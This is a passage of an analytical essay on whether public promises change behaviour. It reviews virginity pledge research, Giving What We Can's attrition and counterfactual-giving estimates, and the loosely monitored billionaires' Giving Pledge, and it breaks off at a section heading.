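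The organizers kept no formal records, so researchers had to ask teenagers whether they had pledged. Most of the evidence comes from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health). Its interviewers questioned 20,745 American students in grades 7 to 12 in 1995 and followed up in 1996 and 2001. For sensitive topics, the students heard the questions through headphones and typed their answers into a laptop, so no parent or interviewer could overhear. One question was whether they had ever promised, in public or in writing, not to have sex before marriage.

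### A delay of 18 months

In *Promising the Future*, the sociologists Bearman and Brückner (2001) followed adolescents who were still virgins in 1995 to see who had sex before the second interview, about a year later. They adjusted for religiosity, family, grades, physical maturity, romantic relationships and other traits. Among 5,679 white, Asian and Hispanic adolescents, pledgers started having sex at a rate 34% lower than similar non-pledgers (confidence interval 17% to 48%). Among 997 black adolescents there was no clear difference. Many black teenagers weren't in the analysis because they had already had sex by the first interview, and Bearman and Brückner warn against drawing conclusions from those who remained.

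The finding became famous as an 18-month delay, a figure that Bearman gave to the news agency AP and repeated in POV's *Interviews*, published alongside a television documentary. For example, if 2 in every 100 non-pledgers who are still virgins have sex for the first time each month, half of the original group will have done so after about 34 months. At a rate 34% lower, it takes about 52 months, or 18 months longer. The same 34% reduction would give a different delay if the starting rate were different. The researchers also followed each adolescent for only about a year, so they could estimate an 18-month delay only by combining data from adolescents of different ages.

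Bearman told AP that 54% of pledgers were still virgins at 18, compared with 32% of non-pledgers, and called the difference "a pure pledge effect". That description is correct only if the statistical adjustments removed all of the selection bias. The final analysis didn't adjust for the teenagers' attitudes to sex, because interviewers asked only respondents aged 15 or over about them. Bearman and Brückner report that including these attitudes didn't change their results.

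The effect also depended on age. Between about 15½ and 17½, pledgers started having sex at half the rate of non-pledgers. The estimated reductions were smaller for younger adolescents (21%) and older ones (28%), and both could be due to chance.

### Too few pledgers, or too many

Bearman and Brückner also found that a pledge's effect depended on how many schoolmates had taken one. They classified about 30% of the schools as "socially closed", meaning that at least 83% of students' friendships and romances with the opposite sex were with schoolmates. In the rest, which they called "socially open", more of these relationships were with outsiders.

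If s is the percentage of same-sex schoolmates who have pledged, their results imply that a white, Asian or Hispanic pledger's rate of first sex, relative to that of a similar non-pledger at the same school, is roughly

open school: 0.98^s

closed school: 0.39 × 1.029^s

| Same-sex schoolmates who have pledged | Pledgers' rate in open schools, as a share of non-pledgers' | Pledgers' rate in closed schools, as a share of non-pledgers' |
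|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 39% |
| 10% | 82% | 52% |
| 20% | 67% | 69% |
| 30% | 55% | 92% |
| 40% | 45% | 122% |

In an open school, a pledge had no effect on a lone pledger, but the effect grew as more students pledged. In a closed school, the effect was largest for a lone pledger and disappeared once about a third of students had pledged. Above that level, pledgers started having sex faster than non-pledgers. Bearman and Brückner think these pledgers were catching up after an earlier delay.

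They explain the pattern by calling the pledge movement an identity movement. A teenager who pledges joins a group whose members think of themselves as different from everyone else. Wearing the ring, going to rallies and knowing other pledgers remind her who she is, and she waits partly because waiting is what people like her do. The effect requires other pledgers, but also plenty of non-pledgers. If half the school has pledged, pledging no longer makes anyone different. In an open school, pledgers may always remain different, because students spend more of their time with outsiders, and pledgers can still be a minority among them.

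On this account, pledges would stop working if a campaign persuaded nearly everyone to sign, so Bearman and Brückner say that a universal pledge policy would defeat itself.

A simpler explanation is that the kind of person who pledges changes as pledging spreads. The students who pledge when few others do must be unusually determined, but once pledging is common, some are just copying their friends, and their pledges would predict little about their behavior even if pledging never affected anyone. Bearman and Brückner replied that this would have to happen only in closed schools, since in open schools the effect was larger when there were more pledgers. They also found that the number of pledgers in a school made no difference to when non-pledgers first had sex. That counts against the idea that non-pledgers in schools with many pledgers pursue them because they have few alternatives, and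 it gives no sign that pledges affect people who haven't made them.

The identity account doesn't fit all of the results. If a pledge works only within a community of pledgers, a lone pledger in a closed school should get no benefit, but the estimated effect was largest there. The evidence for an upper limit is also weak. Only 14 schools had 30% or more pledgers, and the eight closed schools among them contained 85 pledgers in the analysis. When Bearman and Brückner let the effects vary with age, the school pattern was strong only among adolescents younger than about 15½. A pledge may mean less when everyone takes it, but the 30% threshold is too uncertain to use as a rule.

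### Matching pledgers with similar teenagers

Rosenbaum used the same survey but dealt with selection differently. She started with 3,440 adolescents aged 15 or over who in 1995 had neither had sex nor taken a pledge. In 1996, 289 of them said they had pledged. She matched pledgers with non-pledgers on traits measured in 1995, before any of them had pledged, so the pledge couldn't have influenced those traits.

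For each pledger, she looked for the three most similar non-pledgers. They had to give the same answers as the pledger on whether they would feel guilty about having sex and whether they went to church or a religious youth group every week. Among those who did, she chose people with a similar estimated probability of pledging who were also alike in religious involvement, parents' religiosity, physical development and attitudes to birth control. Some non-pledgers were the best match for more than one pledger, so the comparison group had 645 people.

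| In 1995 | Future pledgers | All non-pledgers | Matched non-pledgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to church at least weekly | 64% | 36% | 62% |
| Were born-again Christians | 41% | 19% | 39% |
| Would feel guilty about having sex | 64% | 44% | 65% |
| Expected sex to be pleasurable | 27% | 38% | 26% |

Rosenbaum then compared pledgers with their matches on 128 measures, including family income, grades, friends' drinking and knowledge of birth control. About six should have differed significantly by chance alone, but none did. She waited until after this check to look at what had happened by 2001, when half of the group was 22 or older.

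| Five years after the pledge | Pledgers | Matched non-pledgers | Difference (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had had sex | 72.7% | 76.2% | −3.6 points (−9.6 to 2.4) |
| Had had sex and were unmarried | 53.3% | 57.1% | −3.8 points (−10.7 to 3.1) |
| Average age at first sex | 21.2 | 20.7 | 0.5 years (−0.3 to 1.3) |
| Always used a condom in the past year | 23.9% | 34.5% | −10.6 points (−16.1 to −5.1) |
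| Always used birth control in the past year | 45.7% | 51.6% | −6.0 points (−11.9 to 0.0) |

At least 53% of the pledgers had broken their promise by having sex without marrying. Some of those who had married must have broken it too, so fewer than 47% kept it. But up to 43% of the matched non-pledgers had also behaved as the pledge required. The pledge had no clear effect on whether or when people had sex, how many lifetime partners they had, or whether they tested positive for three sexually transmitted diseases. Pledgers had slightly fewer partners in the past year, 1.1 on average compared with 1.2.

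Matching can't remove hidden differences, such as a recent decision to wait to have sex, but most of them would probably have made the pledge look more effective than it was. Pledgers may also have been more reluctant to admit to having sex, which would have biased the results in the same direction. This makes Rosenbaum's finding of no effect more convincing. However, by 2001, 8.7% of those she had matched as non-pledgers also reported a pledge, which would slightly dilute any effect.

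Her study was still too small to rule out a modest benefit, such as a drop of 9 percentage points in the share who had had sex. But the upper end of her interval for the delay in first sex is about 15 months, so a delay of 18 months doesn't fit her data well.

### Pledges that people say they never made

By 2001, 82% of Rosenbaum's pledgers said they had never taken a virginity pledge.

Many pledgers disown their pledges within a year. Rosenbaum (2006), in *Reborn a virgin*, compared adolescents' answers to Add Health's interviewers in 1995 with their answers a year later. Harvard Gazette (2006) puts her sample at 13,568. Of those who reported a pledge in the first interview, 53% denied it in the second, according to HealthDay's *Teens Likely to Deny Making Virginity Pledges After Sex*. The two strongest predictors of denial were starting to have sex and no longer identifying as a born-again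 Christian. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, reports that the odds of denying a pledge were about three times as high for those who first had sex between the interviews.

Of the adolescents who said in 1995 that they had had sex and then took a pledge, 28% said a year later that they never had. Their odds of taking back such a report were almost four times those of adolescents who hadn't pledged.

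This makes it risky to ask people at the same time whether they pledged and whether they have had sex. Suppose 40 of 100 pledgers have sex within a year and, in line with Rosenbaum's results, 28 of those 40 deny having pledged, as do 25 of the 60 who are still virgins. Only 12 of the 47 who still report a pledge have had sex, so a survey would find that 26% of pledgers had broken their promise, when the true figure was 40%.

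These answers don't show how many of the deniers had forgotten, how many were embarrassed and how many had ticked the wrong box the first time. Rosenbaum thinks the high rate of denial may mean that nearly all pledgers regard the pledge as nonbinding. Whatever the reason, the denials are a problem for the theory that people keep promises to be consistent. If a woman of 22 doesn't remember pledging at 16, the pledge can't shape her view of herself, and she won't feel any tension when she breaks it.

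### The RAND study

*Virginity Pledges Among the Willing* (Martino, Elliott and colleagues, 2008), a study by the American research organization RAND, found that pledges did delay sex. The researchers interviewed adolescents aged 12 to 17 by telephone in 2001, and again one and three years later. Of the 1,517 who were virgins at the start, about a quarter said they had pledged. The main analysis covers the 1,105 of these virgins whose sexual history the researchers knew three years later. RAND's press release, *Virginity Pledges May Help Postpone Intercourse Among Youth* (2008), gives the number of virgins as 1,461, but that was the number of people who answered the final survey, including some who weren't virgins at the start.

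Martino and colleagues gave more weight to non-pledgers who resembled pledgers, instead of choosing matches. They estimated each person's probability of pledging, p, from 22 traits, then counted each non-pledger as p ÷ (1 − p) people. A non-pledger with a 75% probability of pledging counted as three people, and one with a 10% probability counted as a ninth of a person. Before weighting, pledgers were 0.86 standard deviations more religious than non-pledgers. Afterward, the groups differed by less than 0.06 standard deviations on every trait.

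Within three years, 33.6% of the pledgers had sex. The researchers estimated that 42.4% of similar adolescents would have done so without a pledge, a difference of about 9 percentage points. Their figures imply that pledging cut the odds of having sex by about 39%, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 7% to 61%.

Martino and colleagues also found that much of the apparent effect came from selection. When they adjusted for the same traits by ordinary regression instead of weighting, the gap between pledgers and non-pledgers was almost three times as large. Bearman and Brückner used ordinary adjustment in 2001, so selection may account for a lot of their 34% too.

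### Why the studies disagree

The two later studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both estimated that fewer pledgers than similar non-pledgers had had sex, though only RAND's difference was statistically significant. RAND's 9-point effect also lies inside Rosenbaum's confidence interval for that difference.

In a newspaper article, RAND's *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009), Martino attributed the disagreement to age and time. He argued that pledges mainly help younger teenagers, whereas Rosenbaum had studied pledges taken at 16 or older. But in Bearman and Brückner's data, the effect was clearest between 15½ and 17½, the age at which many of Rosenbaum's group pledged. The pledgers in RAND's survey weren't especially young either, averaging 15.3 years at the first interview. Age is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

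The length of follow-up is a better explanation. RAND's respondents were 15 to 20 at the end of the study, and Rosenbaum's were mostly in their early twenties. If pledgers start later but nearly everyone has sex eventually, the gap will close. The delay should still show up in the age at which people first had sex, but Rosenbaum found no clear difference there. However, a 9-point gap that closed within a year or two would raise the average age by only a few months, and her data can't rule out a difference that small.

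The studies also controlled for different things. Rosenbaum balanced 128 measures taken before the pledge, including guilt about sex. RAND controlled for 22, measured after the pledge, and guilt wasn't among them. Leaving out guilt could make RAND's estimate of the pledge's effect too high. But if pledging had already changed what teenagers expected from sex, adjusting for those expectations would hide part of its effect.

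The studies also differed in whom they counted as pledgers. RAND, like Bearman and Brückner, included virgins who reported a pledge at the first interview, even if they had made it years earlier. Since half of pledgers may disown a pledge within a year, those who still reported an old one were probably more committed than most. People who had lost interest and denied pledging would have counted as non-pledgers. Rosenbaum's pledgers had reported no pledge a year earlier, so fewer of the less committed would have had time to drop out. This difference would make pledges look more effective in the two studies that found an effect.

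There are other reasons to doubt that the public promise adds much. A Californian study that Rosenbaum cites found that adolescents who had privately resolved not to have sex were more likely to abstain, but those who had taken a formal pledge were not. That is what one would expect if the private decision affected behavior and the pledge added nothing. A randomized experiment ordered by Congress found that abstinence programs had no effect on whether young people had sex, although it tested whole programs rather than the pledge alone.

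Most of the difference between pledgers and other teenagers therefore comes from who chooses to pledge. A pledge may still delay sex by a few months for teenagers who already want to wait, but a delay of 18 months is unlikely.

### After a broken pledge

Even if a pledge doesn't change whether people have sex, it could change how well they prepare for it. Bearman and Brückner looked at 1,329 adolescents who first had sex between the 1995 and 1996 interviews. Pledgers had about a third lower odds of using contraception that first time, though the confidence interval ran from 1% to 57% lower. Bearman and Brückner find this unsurprising, because carrying a condom means preparing to break the pledge.

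They found no sign of the psychological harm some critics had feared. Pledgers who had sex lost no more self-esteem, and became no more depressed, than other adolescents who had sex for the first time. This result fits poorly with dissonance theory, which would predict some discomfort after breaking a public promise. It fits better with the idea that many pledgers had never felt bound by the pledge.

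Brückner and Bearman's follow-up, *After the promise* (2005), used laboratory tests to measure rates of sexually transmitted infections among people aged 18 to 24. Pledgers had about the same rates as non-pledgers, even though, as Fortenberry (2005) pointed out in an editorial, they had had fewer partners and fewer years of sexual activity. He also noted that 88% of the pledgers who had had sex did so before marriage. Bearman attributed the similar infection rates to pledgers being less likely to use condoms at first and less likely to get infections diagnosed and treated.

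He also suggested that some pledgers had oral or anal sex to remain virgins. This claim got a lot of attention but has little support. CBS News reported that 1.2% of pledgers had had anal but not vaginal sex, compared with just under 1% of non-pledgers. *Adolescent Virginity Pledges and Risky Sexual Behaviors*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out that the claim about anal sex rested on only 21 people. Neither Rosenbaum nor RAND found that pledgers substituted other kinds of sex.

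The Heritage Foundation also disputed the infection results. Its *Adolescent Virginity Pledges, Condom Use, and Sexually Transmitted Diseases Among Young Adults* reports that pledging predicted lower infection rates on all five measures, though the result for the measure Brückner and Bearman had used was not significant at the usual 5% level. But religious teenagers might have lower rates even without a pledge. Rosenbaum's matched comparison found no significant difference for any of the three infections she examined, but these were rare in her sample, so she could have missed a real difference. Chlamydia, for example, turned up in 2.4% of pledgers and 4.3% of their matches.

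Paik, Sanchagrin and Heimer (2016), in *Broken Promises*, studied young women in Add Health who had broken a pledge. According to IBTimes UK's *Abstinence pledges increase risk of STDs and pregnancy in young women*, 30% of them became pregnant outside marriage within six years of first having sex, compared with 18% of women who had never pledged. About a quarter of each group had human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted infection, but among women with two or more partners, those who had broken a pledge were more likely to have it.

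These women may have differed from non-pledgers before they pledged. In Rosenbaum's data, future pledgers already knew less about birth control than other teenagers and were less likely to say they would plan ahead for it. The comparison also leaves out women who kept their pledge, so it covers only a select group of pledgers. We therefore can't attribute the whole 12-point difference in pregnancies to the pledge.

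Rosenbaum's finding that pledgers used condoms less consistently is better evidence of a side effect, because she matched people on their attitudes to birth control a year before the pledge. The matching was imperfect, since 18% of pledgers had expected a partner to refuse birth control, compared with 14% of their matches, but that difference could hardly explain an 11-point gap in consistent condom use. RAND found no clear difference in condom use over the past year, although that analysis included only 484 people. Even in Rosenbaum's study, pledgers were about as likely as their matches to have used a condom the last time they had sex.

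Any side effect may come from abstinence courses rather than the pledge itself. Many teenagers pledged at the end of such a course, and a 2004 review found false information, mostly about condoms and birth control, in 11 of 13 federally funded courses. Add Health's interviewers didn't ask who had taken one, so researchers can't separate the effect of the pledge from the effect of the course.

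## Dropout over the years: the 10% giving pledge

The virginity studies followed teenagers for about six years, and the pledge's organizers kept no formal records. Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that promotes charitable giving, asks adults for a much longer promise and does keep records. Its signatories pledge to give at least 10% of their income, until they retire, to the charities they believe can do the most good with it. They are about 30 on average when they sign, so the promise covers roughly 35 years. According to Giving What We Can, 9,840 people had signed by mid-2025. (The Giving Pledge, which billionaires sign, is a separate promise.)

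Some signatories put a small orange diamond beside their names online to show that they have pledged, but their friends and colleagues would find it much harder to tell whether they have donated.

### What the records count

Signatories can donate through Giving What We Can's website or use it to log gifts they have made elsewhere. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) used these records to estimate how many signatories keep giving. Whitfield works for the organization, so the evaluation isn't independent, but it reached an unflattering result, cutting the estimated value of a new pledge by about a third.

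The records include only the donations that signatories log. A signatory counts as active in a given year if she logs any gift, so someone who earns $80,000 and logs $50 counts the same as someone who logs $8,000. A signatory who gives the full 10% but never logs it counts as inactive. In the discussion of an earlier evaluation by Giving What We Can, one person who signed in 2014 wrote that he was still donating but had never reported a gift because it was a hassle.

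The data can also overstate giving. Signatories could set up a repeating entry, say $100 a month to a charity, and the database kept counting it until they canceled it. Someone who had stopped giving and forgotten about the entry would still look like a donor. Giving What We Can now asks people to confirm these entries every year, but it hasn't corrected the old data. Whitfield's preliminary analysis suggests that a correction could lower the estimate of lifetime recorded donations by 20% or more.

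So we can't tell from the records what share of signatories keep the pledge. When a critic raised this in the discussion under Giving What We Can's summary of the evaluation, Whitfield agreed that the organization has no reliable estimate.

### The attrition curve

The records do show how the share of signatories who log anything changes with time. Whitfield fitted this curve:

P(t) = c + (y₀ − c)(1 − r)^t

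Here t is the number of years since signing, and P(t) is the share of signatories who record a donation in that year. Whitfield estimated the first-year share, y₀, at 59.4%. The floor, c, estimated at 27.8%, is the level at which the decline stops. The decay rate, r, estimated at 48.0%, is the fraction of the remaining gap above the floor that disappears each year.

In the first year, the gap between y₀ and the floor is 31.6 percentage points. Each year after that, the gap is 52% of what it was the year before.

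| Years since signing | Gap above the floor, in points | Share recording a donation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 | 59.4% |
| 1 | 16.4 | 44.2% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 36.3% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 29.0% |
| 10 | less than 0.1 | 27.8% |

Most of the decline comes in the first two years, when the share falls by 23 points. It falls by less than 9 points over the next eight years.

Even in the first year, 41% of signatories record no donations. Vasco Grilo, an outside analyst, found that about 35% of all signatories, including those who signed only for a trial period, had never reported a donation by February 2023. Leaving out recent signatories hardly changed the figure. So a good part of the apparent dropout may come from people who never started.

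The share of signatories who give every year for ten years could be a lot lower than 28%, because the curve shows the share who record a gift in each year and doesn't follow individuals. People can lapse and come back, so the 29% who record a gift in year 5 needn't all be among the 36% who recorded one in year 2.

### How solid is the floor?

Almost everything the model predicts about the later decades depends on the floor. Adding up P(t) over 35 years gives about 10.4 years in which the average signatory records a donation, and the floor accounts for 9.7 of them. Signatories who recorded donations gave an average of about $8,500 a year, so the model predicts roughly $88,000 per signatory over a working life. About 94% of that depends on the floor staying constant.

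Whitfield based a 35-year projection on ten years of data. The standard error on the floor is only 0.8 points, but this only shows that the curve fits those ten years closely. It doesn't account for the possibility that signatories start dropping out again at 45, when they have children at college, or that some return at 55, when the children have left.

The figures for the ten years also come from different mixes of people. Whitfield pooled everyone who signed between 2013 and 2023 because the groups had declined in similar ways. But only the earliest signatories joined long enough ago to supply the figures for years 8, 9 and 10, and they may have been unusually committed. Wildeford (2019), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, points out that early members had to mail in a paper form, while later ones could join online. Whitfield acknowledges that if the people who signed in 2021 are less determined,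 their figures could level off lower.

Jeff Kaufman had already questioned the floor in a discussion of Giving What We Can's evaluation for 2020–2022, which described reporting as leveling off at about 30%. He plotted the same figures and found that the decline slowed but didn't stop. It averaged about 2% a year after the first few years, which he thought was probably too optimistic because the larger, more recent groups seemed to be falling by perhaps 5% a year as they approached 30%.

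Those rates compound over the 35 years. If the floor shrank by 2% a year, 14% of signatories would still be recording donations in the final year, and the recorded lifetime total would be about $65,000 instead of $88,000. At 5% a year, only 5% would still be recording donations in the final year, and the total would be about $45,000.

Newer data also suggest that the figures in the table are too high. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, reports faster attrition than the organization had previously estimated.

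### Why the first evaluation missed the decline

By contrast, Giving What We Can found in its evaluation for 2020–2022 that average giving per signatory didn't fall over time and even rose slightly. This surprised the organization, which in its 2015 evaluation had assumed a 5% annual decline.

The two evaluations don't disagree about whether people drop out. The earlier one looked at the average donation across all signatories, which is the product of two numbers:

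average per signatory = share who record a donation × average gift among those who do.

Suppose 60 of 100 signatories give $5,000 each in their first year, an average of $3,000 per signatory. Five years later, only 30 of those donors still give, but they have been promoted and give $10,000 each. The average per signatory is still $3,000, even though half of the donors have stopped giving.

In the data, fewer people recorded gifts as time passed, but those who remained recorded larger ones, which more than made up for the loss. Less than 1% of donors accounted for half of the recorded money, so a few rich people giving more each year could keep the total from falling even if hundreds of small donors left.

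Whitfield separated the share of signatories who donated from the size of their gifts. People who signed in 2009–2012 had increased their gifts a lot, but later signatories hadn't, so Whitfield left the early group out as unrepresentative. Among people who signed in 2020–2023, the average gift stayed almost flat. Without growing gifts to offset it, the falling share of donors lowered the average across all signatories, and the estimate of recorded lifetime donations dropped from about $136,000 to $88,000.

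Giving What We Can reports that, in the 2025 data, people who stay do give more over time. This offset the faster attrition, so the estimate of total lifetime donations stayed at about $100,000 (the earlier $88,000 plus an allowance for unrecorded gifts).

The average donation is the right measure for a charity that wants money, but it is nearly useless for finding out whether people keep long promises, because larger gifts from some pledgers can offset the loss of others. A pledge to refuse certain work doesn't have this offset, since a scientist who keeps it can't make up for a colleague who gives in.

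### Asking the silent signatories

If most signatories who record no donations are still giving, the attrition curve mainly shows people who stopped reporting their donations, not people who stopped giving. A survey of signatories by Whitfield's team got answers from 48 who had recorded no donations for 2023. Of these, 28 (58%) had given something to highly effective charities that year, and 20 had given them nothing.

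The team then followed up with people who had recorded nothing and ignored the first survey. Six replied, and all six had given nothing to highly effective charities. If the two groups were alike, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

We can turn these replies into a rough estimate for all signatories. First we need the share who recorded something in 2023. About 1,200 people a year signed in 2020–2022 and 600 in 2023, and everyone else had signed long enough ago to be near the floor. Applying the attrition curve to that mix gives about 35%. Now suppose that one in eight of the other 65% answered the first survey. Of those who answered, 58% had given. Going by the follow-up, none of the rest had. The share of signatories who gave to highly effective charities in 2023 is then

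35% + 65% × 1/8 × 58% ≈ 40%.

The one-in-eight reply rate is an assumption, but changing it to one in ten or one in five makes little difference to the answer, which would be 39% or 43% respectively.

Anyone who stopped after the first survey and assumed the 48 were typical would have estimated 73%. Non-response bias nearly doubles the estimate here.

Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion about thousands, and Whitfield has little confidence in the result. Even if 46% of the people who ignored the first survey were giving, finding six non-givers in a row wouldn't be wildly improbable, and the total share giving would be about 66%. The error could also run in the other direction, because some of the 35% are outdated recurring entries.

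The 40% also counts anyone who gave anything to these charities, so it doesn't quite measure adherence. The share who gave them a full tenth of their income must be lower. But some of the 20 may have given 10% to charities that Giving What We Can doesn't rate highly, and they could fairly say they had kept their word, because signatories may decide for themselves which charities are effective.

### Older estimates, and who answers surveys

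The organization originally estimated far lower dropout. Around 2014, it calculated that 1.7% of members left each year and a few percent more went silent, about 5% in total. At that rate, 77% of signatories would still be active after five years. The 2025 curve shows 29% recording a donation by then.

Part of the gap comes from how "silent" was defined. Members counted as silent only if they had had no contact with the organization for at least two years, and answering an email, joining the Facebook group or knowing someone on the staff was enough to stay off the list. Counting the members known to have kept the pledge gives a very different picture of the same people. Of the 386 who had joined before 2014, 186 hadn't reported their income and donations and 43 hadn't completed the pledge, which leaves 157, or 41%. The true figure was between 41% and 89%, depending on how many of the 186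 had kept the pledge.

Wildeford used an annual survey of people in effective altruism, the movement that Giving What We Can belongs to, rather than the organization's own records. The surveys asked people about their income, their donations and whether they had taken the pledge. After leaving out students and people who earned $10,000 or less, Wildeford found that 62% of Giving What We Can members had given at least 10% of their income in 2015, 54% in 2016 and 52% in 2017.

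These figures could understate how many members kept the pledge. Some people give two years' donations at once, often to reduce their taxes. In Britain the tax year starts in April, so someone who gives exactly 10% every tax year might give 13% in one calendar year and 8% in the next. When Wildeford averaged 2015 and 2016, 69% of members reached 10%. Some members may have signed partway through those two years, which would also make adherence look worse than it was. A few others were probably mistaken about having signed, but when Wildeford looked up 59 people who had missed the target, 48 were on the membership roster.

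The bigger problem is that a person who takes the pledge, loses interest in effective altruism and stops giving is unlikely to fill in a survey of effective altruists, which would make the share keeping the pledge look too high. Kaufman raised this objection at the time and expected the true rate to be much lower. Wildeford also found that people who had been members for longer were more likely to be keeping the pledge, which is the opposite of what the donation records show. This supports Kaufman's objection, because the survey would show that pattern if lapsed members didn't answer it.

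Kaufman suggested picking 25 members at random and contacting them by handwritten letter, by phone and through mutual friends until nearly all of them replied. With a response rate that high, even 25 members would provide better evidence about adherence than several hundred members who volunteered answers. The six follow-up replies are the closest available evidence to such a sample.

In the survey, income predicted adherence better than anything else Wildeford examined. People earning over $100,000 were far more likely to keep the pledge than people earning under $30,000. Since a tenth of a small income is harder to spare, this suggests that adherence depends on how much of a sacrifice the pledge requires as well as on how sincerely people made it. Excluding students, members who missed the target still gave 4.5% of their income on average, compared with 2.4% for non-members who also gave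 less than 10%.

### What they would have given anyway

All of this concerns adherence. The pledge effect is a separate matter, and here the evidence is weaker.

Giving What We Can estimates what share of its signatories' donations wouldn't have happened without the organization. Whitfield put this share at about 33%.

The estimate comes from asking donors. One survey asked signatories what percentage of their donations they would still have made if they had never come across Giving What We Can, and another asked for the amount in dollars. Those who gave roughly $40,000 a year or more credited the organization with about 40% of their giving, and most smaller donors with 55% to 70%. Whitfield then assumed that the organization had half as much influence on people who didn't reply, which brought the average for ordinary signatories down to 37%. A separate survey of about 30 of the largest donors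 gave 14%. Weighting the two groups by how much they donate produces the overall figure:

0.81 × 37.3% + 0.19 × 13.7% ≈ 33%.

Whitfield left out four signatories who recorded more than $1 million a year, because there was no evidence that the organization had affected them. By the 2025 evaluation, several donors at that level reported that the organization had affected how much they gave.

It is hard to know how far to trust these answers. Most of Rosenbaum's virginity pledgers couldn't or wouldn't recall their pledge, and remembering a promise ought to be much easier than working out what you would have done if you had never heard of it. Signatories who want to look generous may exaggerate what they would have given anyway, and those who are grateful to the organization may understate it. Whitfield also admits having no strong reason for halving the influence on people who didn't reply.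 More skeptical assumptions give 26%.

The survey of effective altruists gives some reason to think the effect could be larger. About 14% of people who took the pledge in 2018 had already given 10% or more in 2017, compared with around half of those who had signed before 2017. So most signatories weren't simply promising to continue what they already did. But the 14% may be based on very few people, since 3 out of 22 would produce it. The two groups are also made up of different people, and the earlier signatories had probably had more time to finish their studies and start earning. Most importantly, the comparison can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of deciding to give.

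The two results also differ because the 33% is a share of money, while the survey counted people. Most of the money comes from large donors, who say they would have given a lot anyway. A pledge could therefore change the behavior of many teachers and junior programmers while hardly changing the total donated.

The counterfactual share also isn't purely an effect of signing. Giving What We Can recommends charities, runs a donation platform and sends reminders, and a signatory who credits the organization with a third of her giving may be thinking of any of these. About 15% of signatories who said the organization had influenced their giving didn't list the pledge as a factor. Whitfield's guidance attributes two-thirds of a pledge's value to getting someone to sign and a third to supporting them afterward, but describes the split as subjective.

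The counterfactual share is the last step in the organization's estimate of what a new pledge is worth.

| Step | Amount per signatory |
|---|---|
| Recorded donations over 35 years | $88,199 |
| After adding 14% for gifts that people don't record | $100,600 |
| After discounting later gifts by 3.5% a year | $60,960 |
| After keeping only the 77% that goes to highly effective charities | $47,192 |
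| After keeping only the 33% that wouldn't have happened otherwise | $15,446 |

So a pledge that brings in $100,000 over a lifetime accounts for about $15,000 of extra giving to the organization's favored charities, in today's terms. With skeptical assumptions throughout, the figure is $5,824. Grilo's *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* uses giving trends for each year's signatories instead of assuming steady gifts, and estimates $21,400 to $24,000. But it reuses the organization's own counterfactual share, the weakest number in the table, so it doesn't test that number independently.

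### Trying it first

People who aren't ready to promise for life can take a Trial Pledge, which lasts for a limited time and can be for less than 10%. In its evaluation for 2020–2022, Giving What We Can found that about 9% of people who took a Trial Pledge went on to take the full pledge. Whitfield later put the figure at 10%, or 7.2% counting only those who signed the full pledge within a year of finishing their last trial. Whitfield counted trials rather than people, and some people take several, so the rate per person is a little higher.

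The people who take a trial are already interested in giving, and some of them would have signed the full pledge anyway, perhaps a few months later. Their signing is therefore not clear evidence of the foot-in-the-door effect. Whitfield says the organization doesn't know how often people sign because of the trial.

Giving What We Can reports that people who take a trial pledge before the full one stay much longer than the average signatory, and mainly for this reason it has raised its estimate of a Trial Pledge's value from $2,000 to $5,000. Practice may help, since someone who has lived on 90% of her salary for a year has already set up the payments and adjusted her spending. On Bem's theory, watching herself give for a year would also lead her to see herself as someone who gives.

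Selection would produce the same result even if practice had no effect. People who sign for life after finishing a trial already know what the pledge costs, and most of those who found it too expensive have dropped out. People who sign without a trial learn the cost only after signing, and the attrition curve suggests that many learn it within two years.

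## Loose terms and no monitoring: the billionaires' Giving Pledge

People who take the Giving What We Can pledge promise 10% of their income every year, so they can check each year whether they have kept it. Many signatories dropped out within two years, according to the organization's records. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise a far larger share of their money, but they have until they die to give it. Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. By July 2026 it had more than 250 signatories from 30 countries, according to The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

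### A promise that comes due at death

Signatories of the Giving Pledge commit to give most of their wealth to charitable causes, during their lives or in their wills. The pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this "a moral commitment – not a legally binding one" and adds that the Giving Pledge is "not an oversight organization". The organizers publish signatories' names and any letters they have written explaining their decision, but don't track anyone's giving. Gifts to a signatory's own foundation count toward the pledge, as do gifts to donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later.

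The terms don't specify which year's wealth the promise refers to. If a woman signs when she has $2 billion and dies with $10 billion, a bequest of $1.1 billion is more than half of her wealth when she signed but only 11% of her wealth at death.

Because bequests count, a 50-year-old signer who has given nothing hasn't broken the pledge. She may have left everything to charity in a private will, or she may have lost interest soon after signing. Outsiders can't tell which, and she can change her will at any time.

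A signer's death may not quickly settle whether the pledge was kept. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Giving Pledge at 15* that the estate of Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen, who died in 2018 with $20 billion, could still take years to resolve. The aviation businessman Albert Ueltschi signed in 2012, a month before he died. He had already moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs. He gave about $400 million to charity in total, but his will would have left charities nothing if there had been no estate tax when he died.

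Signatories therefore get credit when they sign, but outsiders can't check whether they deserved it until the signatories no longer have a reputation to protect. In Meyer and Tripodi's model, people who don't intend to follow through have the most reason to sign under these conditions. The organizers do hold a private gathering every year, where other billionaires may ask signatories about their giving.

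Signatories can also leave. *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*, Newser's summary of a New York Times report, says that Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase quietly withdrew in 2024 and that Oracle's cofounder Larry Ellison "amended" his pledge with for-profit projects in mind. The investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen signatories to withdraw and says most of those he has spoken to regret signing (Shibu (2026), *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows*). The seven cofounders of the AI company Anthropic have made a separate 80% giving pledge, worth nearly $80 billion, which the company's own filing describes as voluntary and revocable (Sataua (2026), *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

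### The fulfillment ratio

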